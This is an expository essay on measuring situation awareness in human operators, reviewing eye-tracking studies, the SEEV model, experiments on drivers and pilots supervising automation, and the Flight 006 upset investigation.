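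Eye-tracking experiments most often report the percentage of time that someone spent looking at each instrument. Mumaw and Billman (2023), in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, point out that this percentage does not show when the person looked. They describe other measures that do, such as whether a pilot looked at the autopilot's mode after it changed, or how long the pilot went without looking at a display. The captain of Flight 006 might have had respectable percentages for the flight as a whole, but the time since he last looked at the attitude display would have been more useful to know.

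### A formula for where attention should go

To judge whether an operator looked at an instrument often enough, a researcher needs a standard. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues supplied one with the SEEV model, which takes its name from salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its simplest form, the attention that an area attracts is

s × salience − f × effort + x × expectancy + v × value

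Salience is how strongly the area catches the eye, as a flashing light does. Effort is the work of looking there, such as turning the head, and it has a minus sign because it discourages looking. Expectancy is how often the operator expects to find something new, which depends mainly on how fast the information changes. Value is how much the information matters to the operator's goals. The letters s, f, x and v are weights. Dividing an area's result by the total for all areas gives the predicted share of time spent looking at that area.

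A version called the EV model sets s and f to zero and keeps only expectancy and value. Brightness and position may help explain where people look, but an expert shouldn't neglect an important gauge because it is dim or off to one side. The EV model therefore predicts where a well-informed operator ought to look. Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, treat it as a gold standard against which to compare where people actually look. They cite earlier studies in which adding effort, or both effort and salience, back to the model did not improve its predictions for experts.

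In the following invented example, both remaining weights are 1.

| Area | Expectancy | Value | Sum | Predicted share | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude display | 4 | 4 | 8 | 40% | 45% | 10% |
| Airspeed | 3 | 3 | 6 | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Engine gauges | 1 | 3 | 4 | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Radio panel | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10% | 10% | 5% |

An operator's score, or "fit", is the correlation between the predicted and actual shares. Pilot A scores 0.98, and Pilot B, who stared at the airspeed much as the captain of Flight 006 did, scores 0.30.

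This scoring method has some weaknesses. Pilot A could have ignored the attitude display for the last two minutes and still scored 0.98, because the shares are calculated over the whole period. A correlation also depends more on matching the pattern of the shares than on matching their amounts. A pilot who spent 85% of the time on the attitude display and 5% on each of the other areas would score 0.77, despite hardly looking at the engines. The ratings for expectancy and value rely on experts' judgement, although the experts must give them as numbers before seeing the results.

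Wickens and his colleagues also built a larger model around SEEV, called the attention-situation awareness model. Its attention module uses SEEV to describe what the operator looks at. Its belief module combines what the operator has seen into a picture of the situation, which helps guide the next look. This loop resembles the one Adams, Tenney and Pew describe, but it puts the process and the product in separate modules. The attention module corresponds to Endsley's first level, perception, and the belief module to comprehension and projection. If the model is right, people whose looking fits the EV prediction should be better at answering questions about what there was to see.

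### Anaesthetists and a falling heart rate

Grundgeiger and colleagues tested this with 30 junior and 31 senior anaesthetists, who wore eye-tracking glasses while they anaesthetised a mannequin. The critical events came while they were inserting the breathing tube, when the mannequin's heart rate dropped from 74 to 51 beats a minute and a machine gave an alarm. For most participants, unimportant things happened too, such as an operating light going out. The experimenter then led them out of the room and, 10 to 15 seconds later, gave them 13 questions.

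Only 13 of the 61 had noticed the fall in heart rate. How closely people's looking fit the EV model during the insertion correlated at 0.255 with their scores on the clinical perception questions, which accounts for about 6.5% of the variation in their ranks. One author, who did not know whose answers he was reading, judged from all the answers that 16 people understood the patient's condition. Their average fit was 0.829, compared with 0.821 for the other 45, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

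These fits were all high, ranging only from 0.799 to 0.886. During the insertion, both groups spent more than 90% of their time looking at the patient and less than 1% looking at the monitoring equipment. They were like the pilot who looks at one display 85% of the time and still gets a good score. Grundgeiger and colleagues acknowledge that such a narrow range is a problem for a correlation. The high fits also mean that 48 of 61 doctors were unaware that the patient's heart had slowed, even though their looking came close to the "gold standard".

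The share of time that people spent looking at the monitoring equipment correlated with their clinical scores at 0.257, about the same as the model's fit did at 0.255, so in this case the model was no better than a simple measure of viewing time. Grundgeiger and colleagues defend the model on other grounds, mainly that it can handle many areas at once and makes its predictions in advance. Those are real advantages, but the correlation is still small. The paper gives six correlations between fit and question scores, of which two were statistically significant, and the 0.255 was only just so.

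Time spent looking at areas that the model left out, such as the walls and the nurse's head, was the best predictor of noticing things in general. It correlated at 0.416 with a score that included the unimportant events. People who looked around the room were more likely to notice the light go off, but this had little to do with how well they could give an anaesthetic. A researcher could get a high correlation between looking and knowledge by asking about things that don't matter.

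The glasses also did not record what the doctors heard. Some doctors may have noticed the slower heart rate from the sound of the monitor, without looking up, just as the relief captain on Flight 006 learned about the engine from his bunk.

### Six dials and a space bar

De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018) found a much higher correlation in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, but with performance rather than knowledge. In their experiment, 86 students watched seven 90-second videos of six dials with moving pointers and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a marked threshold. A student's detection score was the percentage of crossings for which the student pressed the bar within half a second. The looking score was the percentage of crossings for which the student looked at or near the relevant dial within the same half-second.

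Across students, the two scores correlated at 0.78. After each video the screen went blank, and the students drew where the six pointers had been. Scores for these drawings correlated with detection at only 0.20. De Winter and colleagues, who object to freeze probes on several grounds, concluded that eye movements are a more effective way to measure situation awareness.

It is hard to see how the experiment could have favoured the drawings. The dials made no sound and a crossing was over in an instant, so a student nearly always had to be looking at a dial to catch a crossing on it. The looking score therefore measures a step in detection itself, and students who looked more would be expected to detect more.

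The result wasn't completely inevitable, because students could often have looked at a crossing without pressing the bar. They pressed it in time for 60.8% of the crossings they looked at. They also pressed it for 28.4% of the crossings they did not look at. They may have seen some of these from the corner of an eye, but some of the presses were probably meant for another dial, because each video had between 74 and 115 crossings, or about one a second, and pressing a space bar doesn't show which dial the person is responding to.

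For single crossings, the correlation between looking and pressing was 0.31. It was much higher across students because each student's scores averaged about 600 crossings, which evened out most of the luck. The drawing scores were based on only 42 pointers per student. A drawing counted as right if it put the pointer on the correct side of the threshold, so a blind guess had a 50% chance, and the average score was 57.7%. With 42 answers that are nearly coin tosses, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points between students, and the actual figure was 8.6. Most of the difference between students' drawing scores was therefore probably luck, which can't predict who will be good at spotting crossings.

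The students also had little reason to remember the pointers, which moved at random, whereas a remembered engine reading can tell a pilot what to watch next. De Winter and colleagues accept that people would probably score higher in a more meaningful task, but argue that watching dials for anomalies captures the essence of supervising a system. The task may capture the watching, but it leaves out most of what a supervisor has to understand, because no pointer moved for a reason or affected the other five.

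These correlations don't include the one between looking and knowledge, which was 0.10. Grundgeiger and colleagues obtained it from de Winter by email. If awareness is knowledge, these students had very little awareness, yet many of them did the job reasonably well.

The cycle theory implies that people who explore well find the next fault sooner. De Winter and colleagues also could not test this, because their looking score covers only the moment of the crossing. A test would have to score where the students looked in the seconds before the crossing, preferably in a task where one reading gives a clue to another.

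### Controllers, forecasters and pilots

Moore (2009), in *Comparison of Eye Movement Data to Direct Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared what 11 certified air traffic controllers looked at with what they knew. She stopped each simulation after eight or nine minutes and asked ten questions about each of three aircraft. Controllers tended to answer more questions correctly about an aircraft the longer they had looked at its symbol and flight strip. Looking time explained 9.3% of the variation in overall scores and 7.4% of the variation in scores on questions about the present. Later researchers usually cite a 2010 paper by Moore and her supervisor, Leo Gugerty, for these results.

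Looking time in the last 60 seconds before the stop did not explain how well controllers answered the questions. If the questions mainly tested short-term memory, what a controller had just seen should have mattered most. Moore takes the result to mean that controllers build up their knowledge over the whole session. The result may also be partly because a single minute contains far fewer looks, which makes its totals less reliable.

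Her other results show why more looking isn't always better. Controllers who divided their time more evenly among all the aircraft did better on questions about the future, and this explained about a third of the variation in their scores. Those who looked longest at the three aircraft in the questions had more work left undone later in the session. They seem to have learned more about those three but somewhat neglected the rest. With 11 controllers and many possible comparisons, these findings are only suggestive. Still, a supervisor who saw a controller look at one aircraft for a long time would not know whether the controller was being careful or was stuck.

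In an earlier experiment in the same dissertation, participants watched 30-second traffic scenes, some of them while doing a distracting telephone task. Participants without the task were more likely to answer a question about an event correctly if they had looked at it longer. Moore found no reliable connection between looking time and correct answers among those doing the task. The task left their view unobstructed, so it presumably took up the attention they needed to learn from what they looked at.

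For *Investigating the Relationship between Eye Movements and Situation Awareness in Weather Forecasting* (2020), Argyle, Gourley and colleagues gave 18 professional forecasters a series of flash-flood scenarios, with freeze probes that the forecasters answered by clicking on a map. A statistical model accounted for 28% of the variation in their scores, after adjustment for the number of predictors. That figure includes the effect of the scenario itself, and some scenarios were evidently harder than others or set in less familiar areas. The only significant gaze measure was the time forecasters spent looking at a map of how rare such heavy rain was (p = 0.049). The researchers had picked their predictors from a longer list, which makes a result so close to the 0.05 threshold less convincing.

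People can look more and still give worse answers. Yiu, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze behaviours, situation awareness, and cognitive workload of air traffic controllers*, tested 28 people who knew the basics of air traffic control but were not controllers. In each trial, participants watched three aircraft for five seconds. They then had to match a callsign to an aircraft in one task, mark where an aircraft had been in another, and mark both its position and its heading in the hardest. In the two harder tasks, they made more fixations and looked for longer in total, but their scores fell from 93% to 65% and 71%.

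Yiu and colleagues attribute this to the higher workload. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the easy task had four answers to choose from and the others required a click in the right place. The comparison is also between tasks, so it doesn't show whether people who look more than others during the same task know less. But it does show that a difficult task can make people look more yet leave them knowing less, so a manager who took long looking times as a sign of awareness would be wrong here.

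At the Netherlands' National Aerospace Laboratory, van Dijk, van de Merwe and Zon (2009) tested a case similar to the stuck gauge. They gave pilots in a simulator a slowly growing discrepancy in indicated airspeed and monitored whether and how the pilots detected it. They found that eye movements alone gave an insufficient picture of the pilots' awareness, and that adding the pilots' own ratings gave a fuller one. But a pilot who trusts a wrong airspeed and looks at it regularly will have a good gaze record and will probably also give a confident rating.

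Moens and colleagues summarise a review that covered ten studies using both eye tracking and SAGAT or a variant of it. Four found a significant correlation between SAGAT scores and at least one eye measure. The other six could have missed a real correlation, since with 20 participants a true correlation of 0.25 would reach significance less than one time in five. However, a study that tests several eye measures is more likely to find a correlation by chance. Four out of ten is about what one might expect if the real relationship is weak, but it doesn't rule out a stronger one in some jobs.

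### Turning a look into an estimate of knowledge

Instead of adding up looking times, a computer can keep track of what the operator last saw. Schwerd and Schulte, in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, describe a system that stores the value on each instrument at the pilot's most recent look and treats it as what the pilot believes. If d is the difference between that value and the current one, the pilot's "awareness deviation" is

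1 − e^(−|d| / c)

where c is a difference large enough to matter, for example 30 knots of airspeed. The result is 0 when the pilot is up to date, 0.63 when the pilot's information is wrong by c, and close to 1 when it is wrong by much more. If the captain of Flight 006 last looked at his attitude display while it still read level, then by the time the bank reached 45 degrees, with c set at 10 degrees, his deviation would have been 0.99.

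This is a clever use of a process measure because it estimates the product and compares it with the facts, much as SAGAT does. Ten pilots tried the system in a simulator. In the trials without alerts, their average deviation correlated at 0.88 with their errors in holding altitude and at 0.75 with their errors in holding speed. Some of this correlation is built in, because a gust that pushes the aircraft off its altitude increases the pilot's error and, until the pilot looks, the deviation too. Schwerd and Schulte didn't ask the pilots any questions about the situation, so nobody knows how often the computer's estimates of their beliefs were correct.

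The pilots' complaints suggest that the system was sometimes wrong. They occasionally heard a spoken alert while flying within the required limits and could not see why. Schwerd and Schulte think that pilots probably know about changes they can predict, such as the aircraft's progress along a route, and suggest waiting longer before giving an alert about them. A pilot who has seen that the aircraft is climbing at 1,000 feet a minute expects its height to change. This is projection, Endsley's third level of situation awareness, which a record of the pilot's last look does not capture.

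A pilot can also learn less from a look than the computer is programmed to assume. Mumaw and Billman describe an experiment by Nadine Sarter and colleagues in which 20 pilots flew a simulated Boeing 747-400. The researchers put the autopilot into a mode in which it would not begin the descent when it should. Four pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the display showing the wrong mode but did nothing about it.

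A system like Schwerd and Schulte's would have counted those nine as fully up to date on the mode. They may have been thinking about something else, or seen the letters they expected to see. Or they may have read the display correctly without knowing what that mode would do, which would be a gap in their mental model. Mumaw and Billman therefore want evaluators to combine eye tracking with what pilots say, what they do with the controls, and how they answer questions about the way the system works.

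### One thing measured badly, or two things

Looking and knowledge could be closely related even if their measured correlation is weak, because random error in either measure pulls the correlation towards zero. The usual correction is to divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. Suppose that the anaesthetists' clinical scores had a reliability of 0.4, which would not be surprising for so few questions asked once, and that their fit to the EV model had one of 0.5. The observed correlation of 0.255 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.57.

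Those two reliabilities are guesses. Moens and colleagues found no reliability figures for eye tracking or other physiological measures in the reviews they examined, and there is little evidence that SAGAT is reliable. Without such figures, nobody can say how much of the weakness in these studies comes from poor measurement, though the students' drawings of the dials show that much of it can.

Random error alone can't explain why an experienced pilot would look at the wrong mode and not correct it, unless the eye tracker was wrong about where the pilot was looking. It also doesn't explain why a telephone task would weaken the connection between looking at an event and knowing about it. In Yiu and colleagues' experiment, gaze and answers moved in opposite directions when the task changed, although the different ways of scoring the tasks may have exaggerated this. If gaze and answers measured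 the same thing, they should have moved in the same direction.

Looking and knowing are probably different things, as Endsley's distinction suggests, with looking often contributing to knowing. These studies also probably measured both rather roughly. A modest correlation between the two is therefore not an argument against eye tracking or SAGAT, although de Winter and colleagues' comparison might suggest that it counts against SAGAT.

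Gaze is an incomplete measure even of the process. An eye tracker measures very well where the eyes point, fairly well what a person is attending to, and hardly at all how the person interprets it. A low correlation between gaze and answers about meaning, such as those showing that one in four anaesthetists understood the patient's condition, may arise because the eye tracker missed this interpretation.

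Researchers could find out how much measurement error there is by testing the same operators on two similar flights, with eye tracking and probes on both. If where each operator looked on the first flight predicted where they looked on the second, and their probe answers were similarly consistent, both measures would be reliable, and a weak correlation between them would have to mean that they measure different things. If neither measure was consistent across flights, the correlations reported so far would be very weak evidence about how looking and knowledge are related.

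## Experiments on people who oversee automation

An overseer who misses a failure may not have been looking, or may have looked without understanding that they needed to step in. Reminding a driver to watch the road deals with the first problem but may not help with the second. Experimenters can try to distinguish the two by deliberately making the automation fail and recording what the overseer looked at, believed and did.

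### An expert system that stops working

*The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2019) traces the subject to experiments of the 1970s and 1980s. Pilots who were not in manual control noticed a change in how the controls behaved more slowly than pilots in manual control, and recovered less well. Those experiments timed responses, while for *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris also asked people what they knew.

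The participants made decisions in a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. The system's role varied. At one extreme the participant decided alone, and at the other the system decided and acted by itself. In between, the system only recommended an option, acted once the participant agreed, or acted unless the participant objected. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

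Participants with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed, and those who had kept more control lost less awareness. The loss was in comprehension, the second of Endsley's levels. People who had worked with the automation could still report the facts in front of them, but were worse at saying what those facts meant for the task.

Endsley and Kiris thought that a shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. The pattern of answers gives this some support, because people who had simply stopped watching should have missed the facts as well as their meaning. But passive processing is a claim about how participants came to know things, and the probes recorded only what they knew. Participants who could work out the meaning but saw no reason to, since the system was going to decide anyway, would have produced the same pattern. A bonus for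 understanding the situation might help if the problem was motivation, but it would help less if people can't follow a situation well unless they are acting in it.

A later experiment casts doubt on the idea that more automation always means less awareness. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) divided a job into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They defined ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both. Thirty students had to clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the students had to take full control of the task three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the task and asked SAGAT questions.

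The students dealt with the most boxes when they made the plans themselves and the computer helped to carry them out. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports higher situation awareness when the computer took over the selecting. Perhaps not having to choose left the students more attention for watching the screen. Endsley and Kaber also found that taking people out of the implementing helped while everything worked but made them recover less well when the automation failed. So the arrangement with the best awareness score need not be the one with the best recovery.

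Kaber and Endsley illustrate the problem with a Boeing 747 that nearly crashed into the Pacific after a gradual engine failure. They call it an Air China flight of 1989, but it is almost certainly Flight 006. They write that the pilot was unaware of the engine failure because the autopilot was compensating for it, but the captain knew about the failure. He missed the bank, so an engine warning would not have given him any new information.

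### A bag, a balloon car and half an hour of good driving

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested what happens when overseers do keep watching. The researchers, all at Volvo Cars, ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The crash figures come from 76 of those drivers. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed the videos of the same 76 drivers and timed their reactions.

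Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver sat in the back, because this was a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a person stands in for some of the technology. Before setting off, the participants learned that the system had limits, that they had to supervise it constantly, and that they might have to deal with hazards such as potholes or objects in the lane. Sixteen read this in written instructions, and the other 60 had classroom training.

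During the drive, anyone who looked away repeatedly or for too long got a reminder on the dashboard. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. They got a message if they let go for more than five seconds, and a sound as well after ten seconds.

After 30 minutes without trouble, the car came over a crest and an obstacle became visible 206 metres ahead, about 11 seconds away. It was either a garbage bag or an inflatable copy of a stationary car. About three seconds later, the car in front hid it again. That car then suddenly changed lanes, leaving the participant roughly 60 metres, or three seconds, to steer or brake. The automation did neither and gave no warning. Twenty-one drivers, or 28%, hit the obstacle.

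| Drivers who crashed | Balloon car | Garbage bag | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel required | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 30 |
| Hands on the wheel not required | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 | 12 of 46 |
| All | 8 of 30 | 13 of 46 | 21 of 76 |

Victor and colleagues concluded that an important part of a driver's engagement is cognitive, by which they mean "understanding the need for action". Looking at the threat and holding the wheel are not enough. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

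In Endsley's terms, these drivers probably had the first level of awareness but lacked the third. They perceived an object in the lane but projected that the car would avoid it. The mistake came from their mental model of the car. Many could presumably have passed a test on the system's limits that morning, since they had just been taught them, but half an hour of faultless driving seems to have shaped their expectations more than the instructions did.

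### How good the evidence for a failure of understanding is

Drivers' statements after a crash are weak evidence of what they expected before it. "I thought the car would handle it" is a natural excuse, and a driver who has just swerved may decide that he never trusted the system much. Pipkorn and colleagues also collected their trust ratings after the event. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the automation's ability to handle the obstacle, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 who reported low trust did. Pipkorn and colleagues warn that the outcome may have influenced the ratings, and that the ratings show an association with crashing, not a cause.

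The timings depend less on memory. Pipkorn and colleagues noted when each driver first showed signs of surprise, such as stretching their neck to see better. The high-trust and low-trust drivers did so at almost the same time, with medians of 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the high-trust drivers started steering only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers. At 70 km/h, that difference is about 16 metres. Both groups seem to have noticed something equally early, but the high-trust drivers waited longer to act.

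About a third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel during those last seconds, about half never steered, and none braked. All but one of the 76 participants kept their eyes on the road for the final two seconds. Those who watched the obstacle approach without acting probably expected something else to deal with it, although a few may have frozen.

High trust can't be the whole explanation, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. These 25 tended to look surprised earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed. The difference had a p-value of 0.028, which missed the stricter threshold of 0.01 that Pipkorn and colleagues set to allow for several comparisons. If the difference is real, late noticing also contributed to some of the crashes.

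There is also some doubt about what the drivers were looking at. Pipkorn and colleagues had one person code the videos by hand and counted any glance through the windscreen in the direction of travel as a glance at the road, so a driver could have been staring past the bag. The surprise reactions suggest that most drivers had noticed it. They reacted about two seconds later to the bag than to the balloon car, so the bag was evidently harder to make out.

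Participants hit the garbage bag about as often as the car (28% versus 27%). If many of them had chosen to drive over the bag because swerving at 70 km/h has its own dangers, they should have hit it much more often than the car.

The finding about hands is less certain than the one about eyes. Drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed slightly more often, 30% against 26%, and steered no earlier. Even if requiring drivers to hold the wheel lowered the crash rate by five percentage points, groups of this size could easily produce the same result by chance. The experiment shows that people can crash with their hands on the wheel, but not that holding it is useless.

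### What the drivers did earlier

Someone who defines awareness as a process can reply that Victor and colleagues examined too little of that process. A glance at an obstacle in the last three seconds is a small sample of half an hour's driving, and the theory of the perceptual cycle describes how each look prepares a person for the next.

The follow-up study gives this reply some support. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) examined how 54 of the participants had behaved throughout the drive before the obstacle appeared. They found three patterns associated with a higher risk of crashing: paying little visual attention to the road ahead, concentrating heavily on its centre, and being slow to look back at it when reminded. Pipkorn and colleagues report that the first pattern was the most common, present in 70% of the drivers who crashed. An algorithm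 combining measures of all three was very good at identifying the drivers who had crashed.

An algorithm developed on 54 people can pick up chance features of that group, so it would have to perform as well on new drivers before anyone relied on it. The patterns also differ from one another. A driver who hardly watches the road and one who stares at the middle of it are making almost opposite mistakes, so advice to "look at the road more" would suit only the first.

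Drivers' gaze over a longer period contained information that their last glance did not. Pipkorn and colleagues found that just before the obstacle came into view, about 70% of the drivers who later crashed had their eyes on the road at a given moment, compared with 86% of the others. Once the obstacle was visible, the two groups looked at the road about equally.

Endsley could accept all of this and still say that the failure was one of knowledge. People who believe that a car can manage without them have less reason to watch the road, so their inattention may result from the same belief that later made them wait. The inattention may instead have come first, because drivers who seldom look have fewer chances to notice what the car does badly and so continue to overestimate it. Both may be true of the same person. Tivesten and colleagues' data show only associations, so they can't establish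 which came first.

Victor and colleagues report that the reminders were effective in keeping drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, yet more than a quarter of the drivers crashed. This is partial evidence that poor looking was not the whole problem. A reminder can evidently correct where drivers look without correcting what they expect the car to do.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest an explanation based on looming, the growth of an object's image on the driver's retina as the car approaches it. Someone driving by hand predicts a certain amount of looming and brakes or steers when there is more than expected. A driver who believes that the automation will brake tolerates more looming before acting. A driver who has stopped following the road at that level of detail must first form a prediction, which takes longer than a three-second emergency allows. This could explain why some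 trusting drivers avoided a crash and others didn't. But nobody measured the drivers' predictions, so the explanation is an inference from the timings, much like Endsley and Kiris's passive processing.

### In, on and out of the loop

Whether the 21 drivers were "out of the loop" depends on the definition. Merat and colleagues wrote theirs for a working group of researchers, carmakers and officials from Europe, North America and Japan. They first found that even the specialists in the group disagreed about what "the loop" was. They based their definition on whether the driver is in physical control of the vehicle and whether the driver is monitoring the driving situation.

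| | Monitoring the situation | Not monitoring it |
|---|---|---|
| In physical control | In the loop | Out of the loop |
| Not in physical control | On the loop | Out of the loop |

So a driver who daydreams in an ordinary car is out of the loop too. Merat and colleagues add that these levels of engagement lie on a continuum.

This definition requires a state of knowledge as well as a process, because Merat and colleagues explain "monitoring" in terms of situation awareness. They quote Endsley's definition of situation awareness and say that a driver must understand how the situation will develop as well as attend to the driving. A person who watches without understanding therefore does not count as monitoring.

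On this reading, the drivers who watched the bag and waited for the car to steer were out of the loop. In the everyday sense of "monitoring", the same drivers were on the loop, or in it if they were holding the wheel. But holding the wheel may not amount to physical control. Merat and colleagues describe physical control as a direct link between what drivers sense and how they steer or brake, and a hand resting on a wheel that the car is turning hardly provides one. Pipkorn and colleagues call hands on the wheel a first sign of physical control and say that nobody yet knows how much steering force a driver should also have to apply.

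An earlier international group had defined drivers as out of the loop when they are "not immediately aware" of the vehicle and the traffic because they are not actively monitoring, deciding or steering. This definition neatly separates the state from its cause, but it allows only one kind of cause. It doesn't clearly cover a driver who is watching carefully but misunderstands the situation.

Merat and colleagues' definition is hard to apply. They acknowledge that researchers have mostly measured drivers' visual attention because it is easy to measure, but their definition treats visual attention as insufficient. They also say that researchers can assume drivers are out of the loop if they respond to an impending collision later or less well than they would when driving by hand. Under that rule, it would be circular to explain a late response by saying that the driver was out of the loop.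 They do want a separate check on monitoring, but to fit their definition, it would have to include asking drivers what they expect to happen next.

### Distraction, training and the timing of action

*Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 91 students spent just under three minutes in a desktop driving simulator while doing a number task on a laptop to one side. The automation failed to detect a fallen tree and then a stalled motorcycle. Students who supervised the automation looked away more, and more often failed to respond to the obstacles, than students who drove for themselves. Among the supervising students, those who had to keep a hand on the wheel responded better than those who kept their hands off.

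The difference from the Volvo result may be due to chance, since each of the two supervising groups had only 13 students. Or keeping a hand on the wheel may have helped the students by reminding them to supervise the car when the laptop drew their eyes away. Volvo's drivers already had their eyes on the road, so they had less need of a reminder.

Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, deliberately changed people's expectations, which neither of the earlier experiments did. They studied 96 drivers in Virginia, using an Infiniti modified so that its automatic steering could be either more or less capable. They trained each driver to expect one or the other, and in half of the combinations the training didn't match the car. The drivers went first on public roads and then on a test track, where they sometimes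 had to text or watch a video. Midway through the track session, the car either drifted out of its lane or came upon a slow vehicle that had been out of sight.

On public roads, drivers whose training promised more kept their hands off the wheel more often, regardless of how good the steering was. So expectations can change how people supervise. But the training had no effect on how quickly drivers responded to the surprise, which counts against the view that expectations explain most late responses. Each combination of training, car and surprise had only about a dozen drivers, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The training was also about the steering, and a driver's opinion of the steering may have little effect on whether he brakes for a slow vehicle.

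Several drivers in that experiment didn't brake for the slow vehicle and left the braking to the adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. Not braking could mean that a driver had misjudged the danger, or had correctly judged that the cruise control would handle it. To tell which, a researcher has to know what the system could do and what the driver thought it could do.

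After the surprise, drivers in all groups kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel more, but their trust ratings for the system did not change significantly. An evaluator with only the videos would have concluded that drivers learned a good deal from the surprise, which the questionnaires alone would not have shown.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* comes closest to measuring separately when drivers look at a hazard and when they act on it. Level 2 automation steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. In a simulator, people supervising such a system made their first relevant manoeuvre later than people driving by hand, and came closer to a collision. But automation affected how soon they first looked at a hazard in only one kind of event, in which a pedestrian approached the road from the left and did not step out. The researchers suspected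 a false positive, because when drivers usually first looked, that pedestrian was behaving exactly like one who did step out.

This is better explained by a delay after the supervisors looked than by a delay in looking. But it doesn't show that they failed to understand the hazard. Unlike someone driving by hand, a supervisor has to judge whether the car will respond as well as whether a response is needed, so it can be reasonable to wait a moment to see what the car does.

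### Months of routine use

Volvo's 28% is the share of supervising drivers who crashed in one situation, which the researchers designed to be difficult, with a car that gave no warning. It does not estimate how often supervising drivers crash in general. How much harm a similar weakness causes on the road also depends on how often such situations arise and whether another safety system intervenes.

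Failures also happen far more often in these experiments than they should in a good system. Kaber and Endsley's students lost their automation three times in ten minutes, and Cabrall and colleagues' students met two undetected obstacles in less than three minutes. The owner of a good system might go for months without a serious failure. Half an hour was enough to make many of Volvo's drivers wait for the car to act, but we can't calculate from that how a year would affect them.

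More experience with automation could make drivers supervise it better or worse. If a car often wanders a little in its lane, its driver regularly sees that it is fallible, and Pipkorn and colleagues expect drivers to steer more and trust less when lane keeping is imprecise. Drivers of a car that almost never errs get few such reminders. They may also get out of practice at driving by hand, which a half-hour test can't detect. Drivers in Russell and colleagues' study were more careful after a scare, but they took part for only about four hours, so it is unclear whether the effect would last until the following week.

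Participants also know that they are in an experiment. With a test leader in the back seat, some probably watch the road more dutifully than they would on the way to work. Others may assume that the researchers would never let them hit anything, and so leave the driving to the car. There is no obvious way to tell which effect is stronger.

Merat and colleagues call for research in real traffic and over longer periods. Cameras in owners' cars could record where drivers look and how they handle the car over several months, and how both change as the novelty wears off. The recordings wouldn't show what drivers expect the car to do about an object in the lane. Researchers could ask them every few weeks, but the question itself might make drivers more careful, and researchers can't check the answers by putting a balloon car on a public road.

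## Accident investigations and what they count as the failure

Accident investigators usually have less evidence than experimenters, because nobody stopped the flight to question the pilot and, in most cases, nobody recorded where the pilot was looking. Investigators still have to name a failure, which may be something the operator didn't know or didn't do.

A well-known classification of situation awareness failures combines state and process. In 1996, Debra Jones and Mica Endsley sorted the situation awareness errors in incident reports from NASA's confidential aviation safety database by Endsley's three levels. About 76% were failures of perception, about 20% were failures of comprehension, and the remaining few percent were failures of projection. In the largest single group, 35% of all errors, the information was available but the pilot did not attend to it.

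Failing to attend is a failure of situation assessment in Endsley's terms, but Jones and Endsley count it under the first level of situation awareness, which is a level of knowledge. This is consistent because they sort errors first by what knowledge was missing and then by why it was missing. Anyone who quotes the 76% without the reasons loses this distinction, since the same heading also covers pilots who had no instrument showing the fact, pilots who misread the instrument, and pilots who read it correctly and then forgot. A better display might help many of these pilots, but it may do little for a pilot who isn't looking at the existing one.

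The 20% figure for comprehension may understate how often pilots failed to understand their situation. A pilot who never noticed that the plane was banking can't have understood what that meant, but the error may have been counted only as a failure of perception.

### A captain who did not look, and then did not believe

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Flight 006 upset as the captain's "preoccupation with an inflight malfunction and his failure to monitor properly" the flight instruments. It added that he had relied too much on the autopilot, which "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

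The board's finding is about what the captain did. It considered what he knew about the 747 mainly to show that he should have done better. He had never lost an engine in real flight, but he had coped with a failed or shut-down engine on 11 simulator flights during his initial training. Under his training manual, he was supposed to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, and to hold the controls firmly when disconnecting the autopilot.

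The aircraft was rolling through 20 degrees when the captain took the autopilot out of altitude hold. "Failure to monitor" describes the next 20 seconds or so well, because he kept watching the airspeed until he disconnected the autopilot completely. By then the bank had passed 45 degrees.

It describes the next minute poorly. The captain now looked at his attitude display and saw the horizon line rotate to vertical. He compared it with the first officer's display and the standby display, and all three matched. The aircraft was in cloud by then, and he said he did not know what attitude it was in. The first officer thought the displays had malfunctioned. The NTSB found no evidence of this and concluded that the crew had become disoriented and could not believe what the displays showed.

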